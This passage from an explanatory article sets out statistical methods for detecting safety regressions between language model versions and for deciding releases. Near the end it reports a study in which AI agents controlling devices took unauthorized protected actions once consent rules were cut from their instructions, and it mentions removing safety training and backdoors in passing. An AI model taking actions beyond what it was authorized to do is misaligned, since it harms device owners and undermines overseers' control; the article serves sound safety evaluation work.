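Human reviewers can test for such a bias directly. Responses to prompts whose outcomes changed are the most useful to review, because only these affect the result. The reviewers should not know which version wrote each response. In the invented suite, the dense regression produces about 1,139 newly unsafe outcomes and 1,000 newly safe ones. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the newly safe outcomes but only 79% of the newly unsafe ones, about 900 real changes would remain in each direction, and the apparent regression would disappear. Reviewing 150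 outcomes of each kind would usually be enough to detect this difference in confirmation rates, which is about 2.7 times its standard error. If the outcomes come in groups, the sample should include many different base requests.

Reviewers should also label some prompts on which the grader marked both versions safe. If the grader cannot recognize harmful acrostics, it will record no change when a new version starts writing them, and reviewers who check only changed outcomes will miss the regression.

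## Regressions that are neither sparse nor dense

Suppose an update makes six of the invented suite's 100 categories worse, each with an expected score of 2. With about 20 chance changes per category, each of the six has 11 extra failures, a rise of 5.6 points. This regression causes more extra failures in total (67) than the sparse regression, but the combined test detects it only about half the time (power 0.49).

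Both parts of the combined test have low power here. The equal-weight sum has a mean of 12/10, or 1.2, well below its threshold of 1.95. Each affected category has only a 7% chance of exceeding the max-type threshold of 3.47.

No test could do very much better. If the evaluator knew that six categories had shifted by 2, but not which six, the best possible test would compare how likely the scores are with and without such a regression, and its power would be about 0.72. The methods below are designed to recover part of that difference without requiring the number of affected categories or the size of the shifts.

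### Higher criticism

The best-known method, higher criticism, comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told in his 1976 class notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea from the 5% level to a range of levels.

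For a safety suite, the calculation has three steps:

1. Calculate a one-sided p-value for each category and sort them from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍K₎.
2. For each *k*, compare the share of categories with p-values at or below p₍k₎, which is *k*/*K*, with the share expected by chance, which is p₍k₎ itself. Divide the difference by its standard deviation.
3. Take the largest result over the smaller half of the p-values.

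As a formula,

HC = max over *k* of √*K* (*k*/*K* − p₍k₎) / √(p₍k₎(1 − p₍k₎))

Suppose two of a suite's 100 categories each have 17 newly unsafe outcomes and 3 newly safe ones, and no other category stands out. Each of the two has a p-value of 0.0013. A max-type test gives the whole suite a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant at the 5% level. But chance would produce an average of only 0.13 categories this extreme, and there are two. With *k* = 2, the formula gives 5.2, which is above the 5% threshold of about 4.7 for 100 independent categories.

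That threshold has to come from simulation or exact calculation. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (Walther, 2011) reports that a 5% threshold taken from the theoretical limit gives a false alarm rate of 20.8% with 100 tests, and still 18% with a million.

The limit does badly because a single very small p-value can make HC very large. With 100 categories at the 5% level, the smallest p-value alone accounts for about four of the five percentage points of false alarms, and clusters of fairly small p-values account for the rest. Higher criticism at this level is therefore mostly a max-type test. At stricter levels, clusters account for even less. Li and Siegmund (2015), in *Higher criticism*, report that with 400 tests the threshold rises from 4.83 at the 5% level to 10 at the 1% level.

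Donoho and Jin also proposed a modified version that ignores p-values below 1/*K*. This lowers the threshold to about 3, but it suits safety testing poorly because it discards the strongest evidence of a sparse regression. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, point out that this version cannot raise an alarm unless the fifth-largest score is also quite large.

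The Berk–Jones statistic is a better alternative. It also compares observed and expected shares, but it measures the excess with a likelihood ratio, which keeps the smallest p-values from dominating. The closest published case to six shifted categories in 100 is a simulation by Li and Siegmund in which about 10% of 400 tests have shifts of around 1.5. Higher criticism had a power of 0.54, its modified version 0.73 and the Berk–Jones statistic 0.76. When only about four of the 400 tests were shifted, each by 4, the powers were 0.91, 0.51 and 0.87, in the same order. Walther's statistic averages the likelihood ratios instead of taking the largest. In simulations with 10,000 and a million tests, it appeared to do at least as well as both higher criticism and Berk–Jones.

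### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin's main result concerns how large a shift has to be before any test can detect it. They assume that about *K*^(1−β) of *K* independent scores have the same shift, √(2*r* ln *K*), and the rest have none. The exponent β measures how rare the affected categories are, and *r* measures how strongly they are affected. The detection boundary is

ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

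ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

No test can separate a regression from chance as *K* grows if *r* is below the boundary, but above it the power of higher criticism approaches 1, even though the test uses neither β nor *r*. A test based on the largest score works only if *r* exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))². This condition applies at every β in the range, and it is stricter than the boundary when β is below 3/4.

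With 100 categories, β = 1/2 corresponds to ten affected categories and β = 3/4 to about three. Higher criticism should therefore outperform a test based on the largest score when between three and ten categories have worsened. The table converts the boundaries into category scores.

| Affected categories out of 100 | Boundary for higher criticism | Boundary for the largest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.89 |
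| 6 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

These shifts do not show how large a sample a real suite needs. A shift of 2 in six categories is well above both boundaries, yet higher criticism detects it only 58% of the time, and a test based on the largest score detects it 49% of the time. Walther concluded that the theory becomes accurate so slowly that it is uninformative even for a million tests, and recommended judging such methods mainly by simulation.

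The theory also assumes that the affected categories all shift by the same amount. Li and Fithian let the shifts vary and proved that a test based on the largest score then also reaches the optimal boundary, provided that large shifts are at least as common as under a normal distribution and some regularity conditions hold. When shifts vary this much, a few affected categories are likely to stand out.

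Real regressions vary in size, with losses in OpenAI's table for GPT-5.1 Thinking ranging from 0.1 to 6.8 points. If the six affected categories had shifts of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 instead of 2 each, the total would be the same, but the combined test's power would rise from 0.49 to about 0.85. Six equal shifts are therefore close to a worst case for the combined test, and its weakness against intermediate regressions may matter less in practice than the example suggests.

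### Higher criticism on counts

The results so far assume normal scores, but a safety suite produces counts. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, study a problem much closer to the paired comparison. They test whether the same process produced two tables of counts over the same long list of categories, such as word frequencies in two collections of text. Two authors might use only a few words differently, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

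For each category, they use an exact binomial test to check whether the total count splits evenly between the tables, then apply higher criticism to the p-values. If one table lists the newly unsafe outcomes in each category and the other lists the newly safe ones, each binomial test is a two-sided version of the exact McNemar test.

Donoho and Kipnis look for changes in either direction, so an evaluator testing for safety regressions would have to use one-sided p-values instead. They also treat the two counts in a category as independent, whereas in a safety comparison a prompt that becomes unsafe cannot also become safe. This dependence hardly matters when only 10% of prompts change, and the exact p-values are still valid because they depend only on how the changed outcomes split between safe and unsafe.

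When counts are much larger than ln *K*, the boundary has the same shape as for normal scores. It is twice as high in terms of *r* because both tables contain noise, but category scores already account for this noise, so the boundaries in the table above still apply. The smallest p-value again performs as well as higher criticism once β reaches 3/4.

When counts are low, higher criticism keeps its advantage until β is about 0.92. For 100 categories, that is between one and two affected categories instead of three. This is probably because categories with few changed outcomes cannot produce very small p-values, so the evidence has to come from several of them. Donoho and Kipnis checked both results by simulating 100,000 categories, first with an average of 100 counts per category and then with 0.1. They conjecture that higher criticism is not the best possible method when average counts are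 far below one.

The invented suite falls between these cases, since it has about 10 outcomes in each direction per category and ln 100 is 4.6. Its counts are also coarse enough to affect the threshold. If every category had exactly 20 changed outcomes, the threshold for continuous p-values would give a false alarm rate below 3% instead of 5%. Randomizing the p-values would make them continuous, but Donoho and Kipnis found that this reduced power somewhat and advise against it. The coin-toss simulation used for the other tests gives a suitable threshold without randomizing the p-values.

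Their comparison with earlier work suggests another way to gain power in stable categories. If the normal rate of each count is known exactly, instead of estimated from a second table, the low-count boundary disappears, and even a test based on the smallest p-value can detect shifts of any size on this scale. Suppose many reruns of the old version show that a category averages 0.1 newly unsafe outcomes per comparison. Three new failures would then have a p-value of 0.00015, whereas the exact paired test gives 0.125 for a split of 3 to 0. This reasoning assumes that an equally safe update changes outcomes as rarely as a rerun does, which is often untrue, so such an alarm is better treated as a reason to test the category with more prompts.

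### Other statistics for intermediate regressions

Fan, Liao and Yao's power enhancement adds a component that is usually zero to an ordinary sum-type statistic. Feng and colleagues describe the result as J = J₁ + J₀, where J₁ is a standardized quadratic statistic and J₀ is √*K* times the sum of the squared scores that exceed a high cutoff. If the cutoff is so high that scores almost never exceed it by chance, the evaluator can keep the usual threshold for J₁, and the false alarm rate barely changes.

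A one-sided version for the invented suite could use the equal-weight sum as J₁ and include only scores above 4.26 in J₀. Chance would produce such a score in one comparison out of 1,000. This version keeps the sum's power of 0.91 against the dense regression and raises its power against the sparse one from 0.13 to about 0.8. But for six shifts of 2, the power rises only from 0.33 to 0.37. Feng and colleagues also object that J₀ is negligible unless the signal is very strong. In effect, the method is a combined test that gives almost all of the false alarm rate to the sum.

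Other researchers use sums of higher powers of the scores. The first power gives the ordinary sum, and as the power increases, the largest scores contribute more, until the statistic behaves like the maximum. Xu and colleagues combined tests based on several powers. Unbiased versions of the sums, constructed by He and colleagues, are asymptotically independent of each other and, in several settings, of the maximum, which makes their p-values easy to combine. Feng and colleagues object that the proofs require data in a natural order, with distant items nearly independent. *Adaptive Testing for High-Dimensional Data* (Zhang, Wang and Shao, 2025) extended the approach to a wider class of problems and found that combining just two powers gave good results at different levels of sparsity.

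Many of these tests raise scores to an even exponent, which discards the sign that an odd exponent would keep. The sum of cubed scores has statistical power of about 0.62 against the six shifts of 2, and it does fairly well against both the dense and the sparse regression. But like the ordinary sum, it allows improvements to cancel regressions.

A third approach adds up only the *k* largest scores, which gives the maximum when *k* = 1 and the full sum when *k* = *K*. Zhao and Ma (2026) apply it to squared correlations between variables in *Adaptive L-tests for high dimensional independence*. They cite earlier work showing that the best *k* equals the number of real effects. Because that number is unknown, they calculate the statistic for *k* = 5 and for a series of fractions of the total, then combine the p-values with the Cauchy rule. They find each p-value by shuffling the data many times.

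In their simulations, this test clearly beat the combination of a sum and a maximum when a moderate number of correlations were real, and did slightly worse than the plain sum when very many were real. The simulations concern correlations rather than regressions, but the method transfers easily. An evaluator would add up the *k* largest signed scores and replace the shuffles with coin tosses, or with label swaps for whole groups if prompts are related.

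### Whether to add a third test

The table compares these statistics on the invented suite, each with a 5% false alarm rate. In the last column, the other 94 categories improve slightly, with shifts of −0.3. The three-test rule raises an alarm when the smallest p-value from the equal-weight sum, the largest score and the sum of positive squares is below about 0.020. The figures are approximate and assume independent normal scores.

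| Test | Dense regression | Sparse regression | Six shifts of 2 | Six shifts of 2, others slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score alone | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Combined test | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Sum of positive squares | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Sum of cubes | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Sum of the six largest | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Higher criticism | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
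| Three-test rule | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Adding the sum of positive squares lowers power by only about one percentage point against the dense and sparse regressions and raises it by 11 points against the intermediate one. The loss is small because the third test's false alarms often coincide with those of the other two, so the joint threshold can stay above the 0.0167 that a Bonferroni correction would require. With four tests and a Bonferroni correction, the sum alone would have a power of about 0.78 against the dense regression, and the largest score alone would have about 0.91 against the sparse one.

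The gain disappears if the other categories improve slightly, as they often do in real updates. Higher criticism is affected much less because improved categories rarely produce small p-values. But it makes a poor third test because its power against the six shifts falls from 0.58 to about 0.4 at the 2% level, where the smallest p-value causes nearly all of its permitted false alarms. The Berk–Jones statistic should have less of this problem, and an evaluator who wants a third test could compare it with the sum of positive squares in simulations of their own suite.

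Correlation between p-values is another reason for caution. According to Li and Fithian, even very slight correlation can give higher criticism far too many false alarms, whereas the max-type test is fairly robust to it. Swapping labels for whole groups corrects this but loses some power. Li and Fithian also value the max-type test because its alarms are easy to explain, since they mean that one score was too large. Their simulations supported a hybrid of the maximum and a sum of squares, which is close to the two-test rule, as a practical choice at all levels of sparsity.

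Adding broader categories can help more than adding a third test. Six categories that get worse together may have something in common, such as a language or an attack method. If the suite also includes a broad category made up of those six, that category's expected score is 12/√6, or 4.9, and the intermediate regression becomes a sparse one. Adding 20 broad categories barely raises the max-type threshold, and the power of the max-type test rises from 0.49 to about 0.95. This works only if the evaluator anticipates the right grouping, so a third test is most useful for regressions that follow no foreseeable pattern.

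Every additional statistic also gives the evaluator more freedom to choose a favorable result. Someone who tested the sum, the maximum and the sum of positive squares, each at the 5% level, and reported the smallest p-value would have a false alarm rate of about 11%. A developer hoping for a clean result could instead report only the test that found nothing. The newer methods add choices, such as how many top scores to include, which powers to use and what range of p-values to search. The evaluator has to fix these in advance too, and run the simulation on the complete rule, including any step that selects the best of several values of *k*.

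## From an alarm to a release decision

An alarm from the combined test supports only the conclusion that at least one category has got worse. It doesn't show which categories regressed, how many did or by how much. A developer needs at least some of this information to decide whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

### Naming the categories

Holm's correction is a slightly less strict form of the Bonferroni correction. The evaluator sorts the *K* category p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/*K*, the second with α/(*K* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Every category before that point counts as a regression. The chance of wrongly flagging one or more categories is at most α, regardless of how the scores depend on each other.

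False discovery rate control allows some false alarms to find more real regressions. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k*α/*K*, finds the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and flags the *k* categories with the smallest p-values. If the errors are independent, the share of flagged categories that are false alarms averages at most α.

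Suppose each category in the invented suite has 20 changed outcomes. One category splits 18 to 2 (p = 0.0002), three split 17 to 3 (p = 0.0013) and none of the others is worse than 15 to 5. At the 5% level, Holm's correction flags only the first category, because 0.0013 is above 0.05/99. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all four, because 0.0013 is below 4 × 0.05/100.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to 135 categories of behavior. In each category, a language model described how an original model's responses differed from a modified one's, and a second language model tested the description on held-out prompts. An average of 108 descriptions passed when the modified model had learned from another model's reasoning, and 41 when researchers had edited its knowledge. Using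 new prompts is also good practice after a safety alarm, because the measured rise in the worst category tends to be larger than the real one.

The false discovery guarantee covers only the complete list of flagged results. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, warn that the error rate can be higher among results chosen from that list. An evaluator who gets 20 flags and reports only the four about weapons has no 5% guarantee for those four.

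### Counting regressions without naming them

A dense regression can be almost certain overall even though no single category stands out. Closed testing can then give a lower bound on the number of categories that got worse:

1. For every possible set of categories, test the hypothesis that none of them got worse.
2. Reject a set's hypothesis only if the test rejects it for that set and for every larger set that contains it.
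3. Find the largest set whose hypothesis survives, and subtract its size from the total number of categories.

One of the sets tested in step 1 contains exactly the categories that did not get worse. The test wrongly rejects that set's hypothesis at most 5% of the time. When it does not reject it, the number of categories that did not get worse is at most the size of the largest set whose hypothesis was not rejected.

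The table shows the exact pooled test for sets of categories of each size in an example suite of five categories, each with 13 newly unsafe outcomes and 7 newly safe ones.

| Categories in the set | Newly unsafe against newly safe | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 to 7 | 13% |
| 2 | 26 to 14 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 39 to 21 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 52 to 28 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 65 to 35 | 0.2% |

The test rejects every set of two or more categories at the 5% level, but no single category. With 95% confidence, then, at most one category did not get worse, so at least four of the five did. The results don't show which four, because any one of the five could be the exception. Holm's correction would not flag any of the five.

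With 100 categories there are about 10³⁰ sets, but the equal-weight sum allows a shortcut. The evaluator removes the highest scores one at a time until the remaining scores no longer trigger the sum-type test. The lower bound is the number of scores removed. When categories share errors, *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests* (2021) provides a resampling version with a similar shortcut.

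The combined test already splits its 5% false-alarm rate between two parts, so the evaluator can use Holm's correction at 2.5% to identify which categories got worse and the sum at 2.5% to put a lower bound on how many did. The chance of any false statement stays at or below 5%. In the invented suite, the evaluator would usually identify the category affected by the sparse regression. For the dense regression, the evaluator would usually identify no specific categories and report that at least five or so got worse. The true number is 100, so a low bound is not evidence that a regression affects only a few categories.

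The bounds hold for every group of categories at once, so an evaluator can choose a group after seeing the data. Goeman and Solari give an example with 16 possible side effects of a drug, where the smallest p-value is 0.02. Neither a strict correction nor Benjamini–Hochberg detects any side effects, but closed testing with Fisher's method shows that at least five are real. A researcher who then notices that three of the 16 involve the digestive tract can conclude that at least one of those three is real. The calculation assumes that the p-values are independent, which Goeman and Solari acknowledge is disputable.

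The test used for each set determines which questions the procedure is useful for. Goeman and Solari's *Rejoinder to "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) discusses data on 7,129 genes, in which Holm's correction identified 37. Closed testing with Fisher's method identified no individual genes but found at least 1,828 real effects. That minimum is probably too high, because correlations in these data make Fisher's method produce too many false alarms.

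### What a pass leaves open

If the unsafe rate in one category of the invented suite rose by five percentage points, the combined test would still pass the model about nine times in ten.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) explains why "no detected harm" is a poor rule for releasing a model. In one calculation, an update lowers a score by 0.20, the developer would tolerate a fall of at most 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless the measured fall is statistically significantly larger than 0.05 would release it 56% of the time. A rule that requires the fall to be statistically significantly smaller than 0.05 would release it 0.08% of the time. A noisier evaluation makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder.

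Another simulation had 32 categories, one of which worsened by 1.1 times the tolerance. The no-detected-harm rule released the model in 99.7% of trials, and the stricter rule did so in 2.6%. Because the regression was only slightly over the tolerance, the 99.7% rate is weak evidence of how the rule handles large regressions. But with a single category, the no-detected-harm rule released the model in 92.7% of trials, so correcting for more categories made it more lenient.

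### Showing that a model is not much worse

The stricter rule is a non-inferiority test. For each category, the developer chooses a tolerance, the smallest rise in the unsafe rate that would be unacceptable. The model passes if the upper confidence limit for the rise is below the tolerance in every category.

| | Combined test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | No category got worse. | At least one category got worse by its tolerance or more. |
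| What the 5% limits | Alarms when nothing got worse | Releases when a category exceeds its tolerance |
| Likely result with too few prompts | The model passes. | The model fails. |

Each category can be tested at the full 5% level, without a Bonferroni correction, because the model passes only if every category passes its own test. If one category exceeds its tolerance, it passes its test at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other categories to pass too can only lower the model's chance of passing.

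Requiring every category to pass also means a safe model can easily fail. The FDA gives the example of a drug trial that must succeed on two independent outcomes, with 80% power for each. The chance of succeeding on both is only 64%, and the FDA does not accept a looser threshold to compensate. For a suite of 100 independent categories to pass 80% of the time, each one must pass 99.8% of the time.

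The earlier sample-size formula gives the number of prompts when the tolerance replaces the rise to be detected. The table assumes that the two versions are equally safe and that 10% of outcomes change.

| Tolerated rise | Prompts for one category tested alone | Prompts for each of 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,200 | 20,200 |
| 5 points | 250 | 810 |
| 10 points | 60 | 200 |

Ruling out a one-point rise in every category would take about two million prompts. The invented suite has 20,000, enough to rule out rises of ten points in each category, or of about 0.6 points in the overall rate. If only 2% of outcomes changed, ruling out a one-point rise would take about 4,000 prompts per category. If the new version were one point safer everywhere, about 5,000 per category would be enough even if 10% of outcomes changed.

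These figures use the normal approximation. Zhang and colleagues also give a formula that assumes nothing about how the differences are distributed within their possible range. It would require about 357,000 prompts per category, mainly because it doesn't account for most outcomes staying the same. When they applied this method to small image classifiers, with 35–37 test images per class and a tolerance of three points, every proposed update failed. They have not tested it on large language models.

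Some release rules compare the observed fall with the tolerance and ignore uncertainty. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate that blocks a new model if its accuracy on any earlier release's test set falls by more than five points. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a rule based on the observed change released the harmful model about 41% of the time.

Both tests can give a positive result on the same update. If the overall unsafe rate rose by 0.5 points, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.8, the model is worse but still within a one-point tolerance. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the same situation for drugs. The release decision then depends on whether the developer really considers such a rise acceptable.

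The FDA also requires evidence that a non-inferiority trial could have detected a difference, since two drugs can perform the same when neither works. (The guidance covers effectiveness, not drug safety.) Likewise, two model versions will look equally safe if the prompts are too easy or the grader labels everything safe. An evaluator can check for this by running the suite on a copy of the model with some of its safety training removed.

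### Testing many checkpoints

A developer may test many checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). If ten checkpoints are all as safe as the old version and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice, the tests often compare every checkpoint with the same run of the old version, so false alarms tend to occur together, which usually lowers the chance of getting at least one.

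The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% false-alarm probability among the planned tests. With 0.5% for each of ten checkpoints, the combined test's power falls from 0.86 to 0.58 against the dense regression and from 0.94 to 0.83 against the sparse one. A developer who cares mainly about the final candidate could instead assign 4.1% to its test and 0.1% to each of the other nine.

Retesting a model until it passes can also let a bad model through. A model with the dense regression has about a 53% chance of passing at least once if a developer tests it five times on fresh prompts. Zhang and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which a developer tries 100 slightly harmful candidates and releases any that passes a non-inferiority test. This led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% when they divided the 5% significance level by 100.

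Tolerances also add up across releases. If each of ten successive releases may rise one point above the previous one, the tenth could be almost ten points worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference version or limiting the total rise.

### Stopping at any time

Checking one comparison repeatedly as results arrive also raises the false alarm rate. For an ordinary two-sided test, checking after each fifth of the data raises the rate from 5% to about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking a p-value indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm.

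Clinical trials often deal with this through alpha spending, in which researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% each check may use. Because successive checks share data, five checks can each use a threshold of about 1.6% instead of 1%.

Other tests remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as bets against the null hypothesis. A bettor starts with $1 and plays a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, so the evaluator can raise an alarm when it reaches $20 without exceeding a 5% false alarm rate.

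For a single safety category, the bettor could stake 20% of the current money on each changed outcome being newly unsafe. The money is multiplied by 1.2 after each newly unsafe outcome and by 0.8 after each newly safe one. With 15 newly unsafe outcomes and 5 newly safe ones, one dollar becomes $5.05, which is not enough for an alarm, although the exact test gives a p-value of 2.1%. The betting test has less power because it allows stopping at any time.

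The combined test also has a betting version. The bettor puts 50 cents on the pooled results and divides the other 50 cents equally among 100 category bets. This is valid because, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes, the average of several such bets is itself a valid bet, even if they depend on each other. With stakes of 6.5% on the pooled results and 50% in each category, the expected counts from the dense regression would turn the dollar into about $46, and those from the sparse regression would turn it into about $1,400. Over the whole suite, the pooled bet alone would trigger an alarm about 73% of the time for the dense regression, compared with 86% for the ordinary combined test. Even the 73% assumes a stake that suits the size of the regression. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends simulating the power of such a test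 before using it.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a betting test for changes in model behavior. The researchers send the same prompts to two versions of a model and score each response, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches to tell the two versions' scores apart, then bets on the next batch. The test raises an alarm when its starting stake has grown twentyfold. To allow some change, the researchers can divide the winnings at each step by a factor that depends on a chosen tolerance.

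The researchers removed the safety training from three small open models, saving ten checkpoints of each as they did so. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least changed checkpoints almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They ran only 24 such comparisons per model, so the support for the false alarm guarantee comes mainly from the mathematics.

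Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on ordinary tasks, which made it more toxic. The most toxic version was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a version that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. A safety check can therefore be worthwhile even after an update unrelated to safety.

This test would need changes before it could guide a release decision. It reacts to any change, including improvements. In one experiment, it flagged a model that translated much better than the original. Richter and colleagues also say it is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, and that they have not worked out how to set a tolerance for several behaviors at once.

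After an alarm, investigators often choose each new prompt in light of earlier results. Zhou and colleagues designed betting tests for this kind of search, some of which reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. They use separate tests for finding a failure and passing an audit. The first checks whether any sufficiently large group of prompts falls below a required standard, and the second checks whether this auditor's search will keep finding such failures. Passing the second test supports a general claim of safety only if the auditor would eventually find any failure that exists.

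### What to settle in advance

Both the FDA and Zhang et al. require the analysis plan to be in place before anyone sees the results. For a safety comparison, the plan should settle at least these points.

| Decision | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Categories and groups of related prompts | A developer merges a bad category into several good ones. |
| Grader and its instructions | A developer switches to a more lenient grader after an alarm. |
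| Tests, weights, level and number of attempts | An evaluator reports the most convenient p-value. |
| Tolerances | A developer sets the tolerance just above the observed rise. |
| Treatment of missing results | A category that crashes drops out of the decision. |
| Who acts on an alarm, and how | The release goes ahead because nobody has the authority to stop it. |

*The Frontier Must Grow* counts any check without a result as a failure, which removes the incentive to leave out an inconvenient category. If the developer changes the model after an alarm, the new version counts as a new attempt, so testing it requires either fresh prompts or a share of the false alarm rate that the plan set aside for it.

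### Weighing false alarms against misses

The 5% level is a convention, and the right level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose ten of a developer's next 100 updates have the dense regression and the other 90 have none. At the 5% level, the combined test would catch 8.6 of the ten on average and raise 4.5 false alarms. At the 10% level, it would catch about 9.2 and raise nine false alarms. The 10% level is better if missing a regression does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

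A false alarm may require only a few days of further testing, while a missed regression can affect users until someone notices it. This favors a fairly loose significance level, with a more intensive investigation after each alarm. However, too many false alarms may lead staff to ignore real ones.

One clean retest shouldn't cancel an alarm. If the developer blocked an update only when two independent runs of the suite raised alarms, the power against the dense regression would fall from 0.86 to about 0.74. Analyzing both runs together uses the evidence better, but the plan must include this second stage so that its false alarm rate is known.

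### Separate rules for catastrophic failures

Some failures are so serious that a developer shouldn't wait for a statistically significant increase. With 100 categories, the max-type test needs at least eleven changed outcomes in a single category to raise an alarm, but one confirmed response giving detailed help with a nerve agent may be enough to stop a release. A comparison between versions also ignores failures they share, but a failure this serious should count even if the old version failed in the same way.

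*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) uses a separate rule of this kind in its study of shortened instructions for AI agents that control devices such as home cameras. A shortened version passes only if the agent's success on authorized tasks falls by no more than ten percentage points and the agent takes no unauthorized protected action in the audit. The rule never averages the two results, and a significant statistical test cannot override a failure on either one.

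When instructions were shortened using only authorized tasks as a guide, the agents kept completing those tasks with over 94% of the instructions gone. But they took unauthorized actions with all 12 sets of instructions. The authorized tasks did not test what the agents would do without permission, so deleting the consent rules did not affect the scores. A safety suite has the same limitation, since no statistical method can find a regression that none of the suite's prompts would reveal.

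Observing no failures doesn't show that the risk is zero. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Under a strict rule, people also need to confirm each flagged response. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, 3,000 prompts will produce about 30 false flags, and a rule based on the grader alone would block almost every model.
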